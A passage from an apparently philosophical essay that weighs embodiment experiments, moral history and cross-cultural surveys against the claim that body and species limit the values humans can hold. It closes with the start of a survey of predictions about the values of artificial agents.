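The students seem to have imagined the task as instructed. When they did it for real at the end, they took an average of 6 minutes 54 seconds, compared with 8 minutes 31 seconds for the group that had not practised in imagination. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, watching somebody else wear the glove was enough.

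The association can therefore reverse without any change to the person's own hands. De la Fuente and colleagues think that people may need some asymmetric bodily experience to form the association, but that expecting to be clumsy can alter it later. This fits the distinction between causing a mental process and constituting it. It is also a difficulty for the view that the body limits thought, since here a thought about the body had the same effect as a change to the body.

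Pitt and Casasanto suggest that the reversal is fast because people already have several competing associations between goodness and space. On their account, wearing a glove for a few minutes strengthens one association and weakens another, without creating or destroying any. They report similar flexibility in associations shaped by cultural practice. People who read from left to right tend to picture time running the same way, and a few minutes of reading mirror-reversed text can weaken or reverse that tendency.

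Wearing the glove did not change anyone's opinion of pandas, so the experiments do not support Casasanto's claim, in the publisher's summary, that a little training can "flip our judgments about what's good or bad". If something as durable as a value could reverse in 12 minutes, human values would be far more changeable than anyone who thinks the body limits them could accept.

### Bitter drinks and harsh verdicts

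Research on disgust bears more directly on ethics because participants judge whether people have done wrong. People often describe morality in terms of purity, which suggests a connection between physical and moral disgust. Some psychologists have proposed that natural selection adapted an old response to poison or disease for judging other people's conduct.

Reasonable evidence shows that wrongdoing can disgust people, although they also say "disgusted" when they mean angry. Experimenters have been more interested in whether disgust from an irrelevant source makes people condemn an act more severely. If it does, a bodily feeling is affecting their verdict without giving them any information about the case. One team hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read the word "take" or "often", then put that word into stories about wrongdoing. Others induced disgust with a filthy desk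 or a novelty spray that smelled of flatulence.

*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, describes a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz. In it, 57 people drank Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), fruit punch or water, then rated the wrongness of six acts, including taking bribes, shoplifting, sleeping with a second cousin and eating one's own dead dog. The bitter drink produced harsher ratings, by 1.09 standard deviations compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who drank the bitters was harsher than about 86% of those who drank water. The effect looked even larger among conservatives, but there were only 19 of them, divided among the three drinks.

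*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on whether disgust unrelated to an act makes people judge it more harshly. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. It was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had more trouble publishing studies that found no effect, or tried less hard to publish them. A standard correction for missing studies reduced the estimate to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated it.

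In their analysis, the effect was strongest for tastes and smells, so the bitter drink remained one of the more promising ways to detect it. Ghelfi and colleagues pooled 11 repetitions of that experiment, with 1,137 people in the United States and Europe. Judgments were, if anything, harsher after the sweet drink than after the bitter one, with average wrongness ratings of 71.29 and 70.65 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average after water was 68.94.

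Participants gave the bitter drink an average disgust rating of 5.84 out of 7, so a failure to disgust them doesn't explain this result. One participant guessed the hypothesis and said that a bad taste had made everyone in the stories seem bad. In one analysis, Ghelfi and colleagues found that the bitter drink led to harsher ratings than water but not than punch, which is hard to explain by disgust. The six ratings were also not very consistent with one another as a measure of severity, so the experiment could have missed a tiny effect, though it is very unlikely to have missed one of the original size.

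Later tests of related claims have also found no effect. One well-known study reported that people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film judged wrongdoing more leniently. A replication with a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size found no difference. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) describes three experiments, with a total of 1,239 people, in which disgust did not make participants behave less ethically.

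Even at its original size, the effect would have had limited bearing on values, because a bitter drink that makes bribery seem 20 points worse doesn't change the judgment that bribery is wrong. The failure to replicate it does count against a strong version of embodiment, in which what the body feels at the moment is part of the moral judgment itself. But disgust may still have influenced values more slowly, by helping to produce rules about food and incest over many generations or helping children to learn them, even if a bitter drink has no effect on adults who already have those rules.

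Landy and Goodwin also review a study that set disgust against other considerations, using stories in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's verdicts depended mainly on which choice they thought would do less harm, and much less on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy, so they may have approved an option that disgusted them.

### A drug that makes people more reluctant to harm

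Drugs can affect judgment more directly than a bad-tasting drink does. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. On other occasions, the same people took a placebo or a drug that acts mainly on a different messenger. Each time, they considered dilemmas in which harming one person would save several.

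Volunteers were more likely to say that the harmful act was forbidden when they had taken citalopram. This happened only when the harm was vivid and personal, such as pushing a man to his death to stop a runaway trolley, and not when it was more remote, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers. Crockett and colleagues interpret both results as a greater reluctance to harm others, since rejecting an offer costs the other player money. The effects were stronger in people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

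Because each volunteer took every treatment, differences between people can't explain the result. The study is good evidence that brain chemistry affects moral judgment, at least in the short term. It supports embodied cognition less than it may seem to, because the rival view of the mind as a computer also predicts that a drug acting on the brain will change the brain's output.

Before they took anything, the volunteers already cared about both sparing the man on the bridge and saving the people on the track. The drug appears to have changed how much weight they gave to one of these concerns. If a person ranked the two differently for years and stood by the new ranking, it would be fair to say that her values had changed. Many people take such antidepressants for years, but a single dose can't show what happens to them. It also gives no reason to think that a drug can introduce a concern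 that argument never could.

### Damage behind the forehead

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, helps connect emotion with decisions. People who suffer damage to it as adults often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, yet show little guilt or embarrassment. They also sweat less than other people when they look at disturbing pictures. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six such patients and compared their answers with those of people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and people who had none.

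In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all, and a baby begins to cry. Its parent can save the group only by smothering it. The patients were more willing than either comparison group to endorse acts like this. But like everyone else, they rejected personal harm that served only a selfish purpose, such as killing an unwanted newborn. They also gave ordinary answers when the harm was impersonal.

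These patients seem to have lost a reaction that normally holds people back from a terrible act. Without it, a consideration they had always accepted, that one death is better than many, decided the case. This description is simpler than saying that the injury gave them new, utilitarian values, and their behaviour with money also suggests that it did not. In another study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did, although anyone concerned only with the total benefit would take the money.

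The findings also leave it unclear how much the body contributes. Damasio's theory is that this part of the brain lets bodily reactions, such as a pounding heart, influence decisions. If so, people whose brains receive little information from their bodies should have similar trouble. Nicholas North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) tested people with high spinal cord injuries on a gambling task that patients with ventromedial damage typically do badly on. The people with spinal injuries did about as well as uninjured people. This suggests that the brain region matters more than a full set of bodily signals, but it isn't decisive, since nerves outside the spinal cord and hormones in the blood still carry signals from the body to the brain.

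The age at which brain damage occurs may also matter. Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Two cases are very few, and damage that early can affect much else. Still, the contrast fits the idea that people may need a capacity to acquire moral values but not to keep a good understanding of them. This is the best support in this group of studies for a version of Origin, though the two lacked part of a brain, not hunger, hands or the ability to feel pain.

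### Caring about a pain one has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They may burn a hand on a stove and notice only from the smell. If people could value only what they had learned to value from their own bodily experience, these people would see nothing bad about another person's pain.

Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer (2006) compared patients born with insensitivity to pain with people who had ordinary sensation. The patients estimated pain from written descriptions about as well as the comparison group did, and were about as ready to infer pain from a face. But when they watched film clips of accidents in which nobody could be seen or heard reacting, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings and found the clips less upsetting. Patients with more emotional empathy in general gave higher ratings, a pattern that did not appear in the comparison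 group.

Most people who see a door slam on someone's fingers wince before the victim makes a sound. Patients born unable to feel pain can't remember how such an injury feels, so they rely more on the victim's face and on what others have told them. This evidence can partly replace the missing memory.

Underestimating a pain is different from not caring about it. A father with congenital insensitivity to pain might put his daughter in the bath without noticing that the water is scalding. If he pulls her out as soon as she screams, he misjudged the water but still cares about her pain. Danziger and colleagues measured patients' ratings and emotional responses, not how much they would give up to spare somebody pain, so their study can't show that the patients cared about others' pain exactly as other people do. But it does make it hard to maintain that people must have felt pain themselves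 to understand it in others and be moved by it.

The patients could still feel fear, grief and hunger, and might have understood pain by comparison with these forms of suffering. They had also spent their lives with people who cried out, complained and told them to be careful. The case is evidence against the idea that each value depends closely on its own bodily source. It is still compatible with the weaker claim that a creature that had never suffered in any way could not come to care about suffering.

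### Madeleine's hands

The dispute about how much body a person needs to share other people's understanding has centred on Madeleine, a patient the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was sixty, blind from birth and disabled by cerebral palsy. Other people had always done everything for her, and she had never used her hands, which she thought were useless. Yet she spoke intelligently and eloquently, and had learned a great deal from people who read to her.

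Madeleine's case seems to contradict Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of McDowell who stresses how much people do without reasons in mind. Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that computers would not understand ordinary life because they lacked human bodies. Recognising a chair, for example, takes more than knowing a list of shapes. A chair is for sitting on, and its point depends on people getting tired and having bodies that bend in certain places. Douglas Lenat, who was trying to write common sense into a computer as a vast set of statements, cited Madeleine as proof that someone could get such knowledge from words. Dreyfus replied that she was nothing like a set of statements. She had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that others could move around the world, and this allowed her to imagine herself in situations that people described to her.

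The sociologist Harry Collins argued against Dreyfus in a 1996 review. Collins agreed that human bodies shape human language and practices. A community whose members' legs didn't bend would probably not have invented chairs. But he argued that this is true of the community as a whole, and that an individual member can learn its language, and the understanding that goes with it, with very little of the typical body. On his account, Madeleine needed to take part in conversation. By the same reasoning, a computer's main problem would be that nobody had found a way to bring it into human social life, and its lack of legs would matter much less.

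Applied to values, Collins's position divides Origin into two parts. Human bodies in general may explain why values such as hospitality or physical courage exist, but a particular person's body does not determine whether she can hold them. A woman who has never been able to run toward danger can still admire those who do, and be ashamed when she avoids a difficult conversation. If this is right, people can hold values that their own bodies would not have produced, and a defender of the confinement claim needs to explain why a different kind of agent could never acquire them in the same way.

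Dreyfus's reply has some force, because Madeleine could be hungry, cold or lonely like other people, and these experiences matter more to values than the use of her hands does. Sacks's account of her treatment suggests that the missing experience of using her hands also made a difference. He found that her hands had normal sensation, and suggested that the nurses sometimes leave her food slightly out of reach. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out and grabbed a bagel. She then explored everything she could touch, asked for clay, and within about a year had a local reputation as a sculptor. Decades of listening to books had apparently not given her a passion for sculpture, though they may have helped her understand what a sculptor was.

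Collins and his colleagues later tested the point about conversation with "imitation games", in which a judge types questions to two hidden people, one of whom is pretending to be something he is not. Colour-blind people were good at passing for people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch were much worse at passing for people who had it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about red and green since childhood, whereas talk about perfect pitch is rare outside music.

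The judges tested whether people could talk convincingly about colour, which someone might do without caring about it. Everyone who has taken part in such games had a living body with needs of its own, as did Madeleine and the patients who feel no pain. Human cases can show how little any one bodily capacity matters to a person who has grown up in conversation with others, but not what would happen to a learner that had the conversation without any bodily needs.

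## What moral history and cross-cultural surveys show

Human bodies have changed little since 1700, apart from better health and longer lives, but human values seem to have changed a great deal. Few Europeans then thought slavery should be illegal everywhere, and almost all think so now. Changes like this are the main historical objection to the confinement claim. A defender can reply that the changes are shallower than they look, or that people have only applied old values to new cases.

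### Evoconservatism

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell use "evoconservatives" for writers who think evolution tightly limits whom people can care about, and who draw conservative political conclusions from this. These writers start from a common account of how morality evolved. Early humans could hunt mammoths and other dangerous animals with spears only if they cooperated and shared the meat. Groups that cooperated well also beat their rivals, often violently. On this account, morality governed how people treated members of their own group, and kindness to outsiders was a harmful mistake.

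The psychologist Jonathan Haidt infers that love within groups may be the most that people can achieve. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner apply a similar thought to international law. They argue that we shouldn't expect individuals to be altruistic toward people who are physically and culturally distant, or expect institutions to do any better. Buchanan and Powell find four different claims in this literature:

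1. Inclusive moralities are mere aspirations, with no real effect on what people do.
2. Where such moralities do take hold, they will not last.
3. Human concern has already widened about as far as it can.
4. Attempts to widen it further will meet resistance from evolved tendencies.

Buchanan and Powell largely accept the claim about resistance, but think it is too vague for anyone to use it to predict which reforms will fail. The other three claims are more useful here. The confinement claim is a truism unless its defenders predict that people will not come to hold certain values. Evoconservatives do predict this, but only about concern for others.

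Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are pessimistic for a related reason. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), they argue that moral progress has lagged far behind technological progress. People can still learn about ethics from the Buddha and Plato's Socrates, but the physics of that period is obsolete. They also think voters in rich countries care too little about future generations and the distant poor to pass the laws needed to address climate change and global inequality. They therefore want more research into drugs and other biomedical means of making people more altruistic.

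Persson and Savulescu deny that humans are "hard-wired" for narrow concern, a view that Buchanan and Powell had attributed to them. They think imagination and moral reasoning can extend sympathy a long way, though strangers will never matter to us as much as our friends do. Moral history also suggests that human values need not be narrow. If the Buddha taught compassion for every creature that suffers, then someone held a very inclusive value 2,500 years ago, though getting other people to live by it has been slow.

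### How concern widens and narrows

Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it. Biologists call a trait like this *adaptively plastic*, because the organism has evolved to develop differently in different surroundings. Buchanan and Powell think human hostility to outsiders is similar.

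They first argue that a band attacking every stranger would lose the trading partners, allies and spouses that hunter-gatherers commonly found outside their own group. Selection should therefore have favoured people who could be hostile or friendly as circumstances required.

On this theory, the circumstances that matter most are signs of threat, such as raids, infectious disease and competition for scarce food. Concern narrows when people grow up among such signs and can widen when they don't. Children also learn about threats from what adults say, so a false rumour may have the same effect as a real raid. Buchanan and Powell prefer to compare the mechanism to a dial rather than a switch, since a society can be generous to foreigners and still treat its own women badly.

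People can also change the conditions they live in. Medicine reduces infection, better farming makes sharing easier, and courts and markets let strangers deal with one another safely. Buchanan and Powell conclude that inclusive morality is a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where life is fairly safe and prosperous. They add that it can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have.

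Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, where players split a sum of money. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) found that people in societies with more developed markets made fairer offers to strangers. But people who belonged to a world religion also made fairer offers, and a correlation across societies can't show whether markets make people fair or fair dealing helps markets grow. Other researchers have found more xenophobia where infectious disease is common, but those places also tend to be poor, so the correlation doesn't show that disease is the cause.

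Persson and Savulescu accept that hostility can change but object that ending it does not produce concern. A merchant may stop fearing foreigners, trade with them honestly for years and still not care whether they drown. Buchanan and Powell agree that safety alone does not produce concern. They also appeal to "open-ended normativity", the capacity to reflect on moral norms and revise them even when the revision reduces biological fitness.

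The two parts of the theory have very different implications for confinement. Plasticity is compatible with it. A water flea can grow a helmet or do without one, but it can't grow wings, and a defender of confinement could say that generosity and tribalism are likewise both options that evolution built into human beings. Only open-ended normativity would take people beyond that built-in range. Buchanan and Powell define this capacity as open-ended, but the definition doesn't establish that humans have it. People have revised their moralities a great deal, and nobody knows whether there is a limit. Buchanan and Powell write that the evolutionary "leash" is much longer than conservatives think, but they don't say that humans are free of it.

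### The abolition of British slavery

In 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Slavery was legal throughout Britain's Caribbean colonies, and British ships carried tens of thousands of captives across the Atlantic every year. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. An act of 1833 provided for the emancipation of about 800,000 enslaved people. It gave their owners £20 million but gave the people themselves nothing, and most had to work as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

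Buchanan and Powell stress how well the campaigners understood persuasion. Many British people believed that Africans were not rational enough to have natural rights, so abolitionists arranged for freed slaves to lecture and publish. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography of 1789 went through nine editions in his lifetime. To make people feel the cruelty of the trade, the campaigners distributed a plan of the Liverpool ship *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of captives lying side by side in rows. They also gave clergymen ready-made sermons. Because of printing and rising literacy, these efforts reached far more people. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed an early petition, although the town sold goods to slave traders and spun cotton that slaves had grown.

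Planters, shipowners and Liverpool merchants led the opposition to abolition. Some argued that Africans were inferior, but they relied at least as much on predictions that abolition would ruin the colonies, hand the trade to France and lead freed slaves to take revenge. Enslaved people fought for their freedom before Parliament abolished slavery. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804, and a rebellion in Jamaica at Christmas 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not continue.

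Abolition would be weak evidence about British values if Britain had stopped profiting from slavery. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the plantations were in decline and that this did more than humanitarian feeling to end slavery. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that they were still profitable when Parliament banned the trade. Self-interest may explain some of the votes, but it is hard to see how it could explain Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated cost the country nearly 2 per cent of national income a year.

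People who had been slaves valued their own freedom without needing an argument for it, but that is different from thinking that nobody should be a slave. The Maroons of Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants, won their freedom by fighting the British, then agreed in their treaties of 1739 to return future runaways. Opposing all slavery took more than the dislike of captivity that humans share with other animals.

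Abolition fits the luxury good theory, since Britain in the late eighteenth century was richer and more literate than ever before. But the theory is about what large numbers of people come to accept, while the confinement claim is about what any human could accept. In the fourth century, in a much poorer world, Bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached that no one could own a being made in the image of God. He changed few minds, but his sermon shows that a human could hold this value about 1,400 years before the London committee met.

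### Concern for animals

In 1800 the House of Commons rejected a bill to ban bull-baiting, in which dogs attack a tethered bull. William Windham, the Secretary at War, objected that it would take away the amusements of the poor while the rich went on hunting. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822 and banned bull-baiting in 1835. Britain and many other countries later passed laws on slaughter, animal experiments and cages for hens.

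Some of the same people campaigned against both slavery and cruelty to animals. William Wilberforce, who had led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, helped to found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. The two movements also used similar methods. Buchanan and Powell compare films of factory farms with the abolitionists' pictures of slave ships, and note that animal campaigners also publicised scientific evidence that animals feel pain and fear. Farmers and researchers who would have to pay for better treatment have often opposed reform. Others have opposed it on philosophical grounds. In a 2001 debate with Peter Singer, for example, the judge Richard Posner used evolutionary arguments to defend favouring our own species.

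Animals cannot petition, rebel or return a favour, so moral concern for them is hard to explain if morality is a bargain between people who can help or harm one another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that domestication brought some animals into an enlarged cooperative society. But a hen in a battery cage is forced to take part, and her owner would usually make more money by ignoring her interests. Buchanan and Powell add that early humans who restricted their use of animals would have given up a lot of food, skins and labour.

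Jains, Buddhists and Hindus were avoiding meat long before anyone was rich by modern standards, which is an obvious objection to the luxury good theory. One reply is that they may have done so to escape the cycle of rebirth, not for the animals' own sake. That doesn't fit all the evidence. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts carved that protected many species from slaughter and announced medical care for animals as well as people.

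The change in behaviour is also smaller than the change in the law. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, far more than ever before. If a value is a standard for ranking options, a shopper who deplores factory farming but buys the cheapest chicken probably still values animal welfare but ranks it below price. She would gladly choose a chicken that had lived outdoors if it cost the same. Evoconservatives can fairly say that most people's concern for animals is weak, but it does have some effect, because voters have accepted laws that make their food more expensive.

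### What sixty societies approve of

The best-known cross-cultural survey of moral codes found strong agreement between societies. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven morally good.

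To test this, they searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the major regions of the world. They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases where one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of them, the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admired because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

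The number is less decisive than it looks, because the archive had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours for the average society. The categories are also broad. "Reciprocity" includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that admired vengeance and one that admired mercy would both have counted as approving of it. The study did not measure what people do when two of the values conflict, which is where moral codes might differ most.

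In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to look for words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The computer's results agreed with the earlier coding by hand. But both studies used the same archive, so any tendency of anthropologists to notice some values and miss others would affect both.

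Both studies also looked only for values that the theory had named in advance. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects purity and disgust, and Curry and colleagues do leave purity out because, they argue, it has no clear connection with cooperation. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives its categories from traditional lists of acts that were supposed to bring divine punishment, which is a better way to find unfamiliar values.

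Even if all seven values are universal, human bodies need not be the reason. Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, points out that similarities between cultures need not come from similar genes. Any people that lives in groups has to deal with cheats and quarrels, and may well invent similar rules for doing so. Garvey also suggests that laws and courts now do much of what moral instincts evolved to do, so the instincts may have weakened, as the eyes of cave fish did in the dark.

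The findings partly support Sharing by suggesting that humans have a good deal in common. But Sharing also requires other species to be different, and game theory is not specific to humans. Curry and colleagues cite animals that help their kin, defer to stronger rivals and respect one another's territory. If the theory is right, any intelligent species that had to cooperate would probably approve of much the same seven things.

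### Whom people count

People can agree that they should help their group but disagree about who belongs to it and what they owe outsiders. *Moral Universalism* reports a survey of 64,000 people in 60 countries on how equally they would treat strangers and people close to them. Answers varied widely both between and within countries, mostly because people held different moral views about how to treat different relationships. Members of a species can therefore share values while disagreeing deeply about whom those values cover.

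The psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues (2016) developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure this coverage. People place 30 entities, including a relative, a foreigner, a murderer, a fish and a coral reef, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside. Each entity scores from 3 points for the inner circle down to 0 for outside, so totals run from 0 to 90. In six studies, people with higher scores were more willing to volunteer and donate organs, and said they were more willing to die to save others.

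In a later study of 36 countries, Kelly Kirkland and colleagues found smaller moral circles among people who trusted others less and who thought that society was breaking down. People who saw more economic inequality around them also had smaller circles, but official measures of inequality were not related to circle size. This fits Buchanan and Powell's suggestion that believing in a threat can matter as much as facing one. Another possible explanation is that people who care little about others are more inclined to think badly of society.

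Research on children casts doubt on the idea that a strong preference for humans is innate. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom (2021) asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, whom to save when they could not save everyone. Nearly all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. They cared less about pigs, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human.

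Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from others to rank humans so far above animals. Small children may not fully understand death, and their concern for animals may itself be partly learned, for instance from picture books about talking pigs. Still, the result is the reverse of what an evoconservative would expect. In stories about moral progress, concern begins with the family and slowly spreads to animals, but these children seem to have begun with a good deal of concern for animals and would presumably lose some of it as they grew up.

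### New values or old ones extended

Josiah Wedgwood's medallion for the abolitionists showed a kneeling African and the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The question appealed to a value its audience already held. British people agreed that one should not enslave one's brother, and the abolitionists wanted them to recognize Africans as their brothers. A defender of confinement can describe most moral progress this way, as existing sympathy and fairness applied to new cases. In Singer's escalator of reason, reasoning similarly carries people from one case to the next.

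One version of this reply is that sympathy evolved to respond to nearby suffering, and modern media trigger it with photographs that make distant suffering seem near. Buchanan and Powell answer that nearness has never been enough to produce sympathy. Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, many of whom were neighbours. A photograph of a starving child moves people who already think that such a child matters morally.

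They also argue that inclusive morality can't be a mere by-product of older abilities, because humans could reason, follow rules and imagine other points of view for tens of thousands of years before it became common. Something else was therefore needed, but by their own account it may largely have been safety and prosperity. Old abilities in new conditions could still explain most of inclusive morality.

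Changes other than the widening of moral concern offer better candidates for new values. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) proposes sustainability, which people articulated clearly only in the late twentieth century. Hopster thinks it does not reduce to older goods such as health, beauty or knowledge. In *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) discuss new concepts such as sexual harassment, which let people recognise and explain a wrong that had had no name. The paper also describes values that people have dropped. Many societies once condemned lending money at interest, but few people now see anything wrong with a mortgage.

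Whether sustainability is a new value depends on why a person values it. If villagers who live by fishing in a lake limit their catch so that their grandchildren can eat, they are extending an old concern for their children. Now suppose they are all about to move away, nobody will ever need the lake again, and they could make a little money by fishing it empty. A villager who still thinks that would be wrong has a value that concern for grandchildren can't explain. Some people would feel this way and others would not, so "sustainability" may refer to an extended value in one person and a new one in another.

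Tracing a new value to an older one is not much use after the fact, because someone defending the view that body and species limit values can always find an older value that is general enough, such as respect for nature. Someone in 1700 who knew all about human sympathy and fairness could not have predicted that they would lead to abolition, since they had coexisted with slavery for thousands of years. If "extending sympathy" is consistent with keeping slaves, freeing them and giving up meat, then starting with sympathy doesn't limit people's values very much.

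### Celibacy and antinatalism

Some people hold values that oppose reproduction, which should be impossible if bodily needs set the limits of human values. Catholic priests and Buddhist monks promise lifelong celibacy, and many keep the promise. The Shakers, a Christian sect that took root in America in the 1770s, required celibacy of every member. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, many of whom had joined as adults or grown up as orphans in their care. They now have only a handful.

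A monk's celibacy may still help pass on his genes through his relatives. Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues (2022) studied Tibetan villages in western China where families used to send a younger son to the monastery. They found that men with a monk for a brother had more children than other men, probably because they faced less competition over the family's land and animals. This could explain why parents favoured the custom, but it doesn't show that the monk values having nephews. He may endorse a life without worldly attachments, and the claim that body and species limit an agent's values is about what the agent endorses.

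The Shakers are harder to explain this way, because whole families joined and stopped having children. Their decline supports the evoconservative claim that some values do not last. But people also pass on values by teaching, and the Catholic clergy has sustained itself for centuries by recruiting new members.

Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, goes further, since everyone's acceptance of it would end the species. The philosopher David Benatar defends it in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) with an argument about what a person gains and loses by existing:

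| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Absence of pain is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Absence of pleasure is not bad |

Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. For example, we are glad that no one is suffering on Mars, but we don't grieve for the happy Martians who might have lived there. On this view, never existing has no drawback, whereas every actual life contains some pain. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that humanity should die out by ceasing to have children.

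Most philosophers reject Benatar's argument for antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, often by denying that the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody it is good for. The argument is relevant here even if it is unsound, because Benatar and others endorse its conclusion, and some people who want children decide against having them for similar reasons. No account of human needs would have led anyone to expect this value.

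Benatar's argument also shows that calling a value an extension of an old one does little to defend the claim that body and species limit an agent's values. Benatar starts from the ordinary thought that suffering is bad and adds a claim about people who never exist. If the result is only an extension of sympathy, then extending sympathy can lead someone to favour human extinction.

The confinement claim is that members of a species *cannot* hold certain values, so one sincere antinatalist is enough to show that humans can hold this one. Antinatalists are rare, and antinatalism may well never spread, but that would matter only if the claim were about which values are likely to spread.

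### What the record leaves out

This evidence can show only that the range of values humans can hold is at least as wide as the record. A value missing from the record may just be one that nobody has had occasion to consider. In 1600, for example, there was no record of anyone valuing a stable climate.

The philosopher John Danaher, who wants to map the values that future societies might hold, thinks that existing theories already list most of the goods a society could recognise, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Hopster replies that the list has grown before. They agree that a world in which people valued only the pleasure of scratching their knees is too far-fetched to worry about. Hopster's reason is that we know of no process that would lead to such a world, which doesn't show that humans could never reach it.

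Buchanan and Powell mention a prediction by some psychologists that humans could not adopt a moral system in which intentions never mattered, so that tripping over a child was as bad as kicking him. Defenders of the view that our species limits our values need claims of this kind, and a single society that blamed people this way would refute this one. The historical evidence so far is only suggestive. Sauer and colleagues report an argument that people once gave more weight to what someone had caused and less to what she had meant. That would show that the balance can shift, but not that intentions could stop mattering altogether.

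Repeated failure to live by a value would be better evidence of a limit than the mere absence of that value. In the early twentieth century, the founders of many Israeli kibbutzim tried to weaken the private family, and their children slept in communal houses away from their parents. Mothers in particular came to resent this, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given it up. The anthropologist Melford Spiro went to study how culture shapes human nature, but came to think that human nature was reshaping the culture. Other explanations are possible, since the kibbutzim were small communities surrounded by people who lived in families, and they could eventually afford bigger homes. The founders sincerely endorsed collective upbringing and practised it for decades, which shows that humans can hold the ideal, though they may find it hard to live by.

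## Four predictions about the values of artificial agents

Everyone in the historical record had a human body, so history cannot show what an agent without one would value. Several writers have tried to work this out from theory. Those who trace an agent's values to its body and circumstances have reached three incompatible conclusions. Some think artificial agents will share our values, some think their values will be foreign to us, and some think they will have no values of their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects this premise and holds that an artificial agent could value almost anything.

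Most of these writers are concerned with *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act on values people would want them to have. Their dispute bears on Universality, the step that extends the confinement claim to every agent.

### Bodies in a shared world

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI with full human intelligence would need a body, and that living in our world with a body would give it roughly our moral outlook. It might still behave badly, as people do. Cruz expects the values of such AIs to vary about as much as human values do.

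The argument depends on three conditions that Cruz thinks every human morality grows out of:

1. Resources are finite. If a robot and a farmer both need the water in a reservoir, each has to take account of what the other wants. This raises questions about fairness, returning favours and punishment.
2. Agents need one another's help to flourish fully, so they have to treat others as partners and not just as obstacles.
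3. The world is full of tools, buildings, shared knowledge and culture. An agent that wants to use them has to learn the norms of the people who made them.

An AI with a body would live under the same conditions, so Cruz concludes that it would have the same moral foundations.

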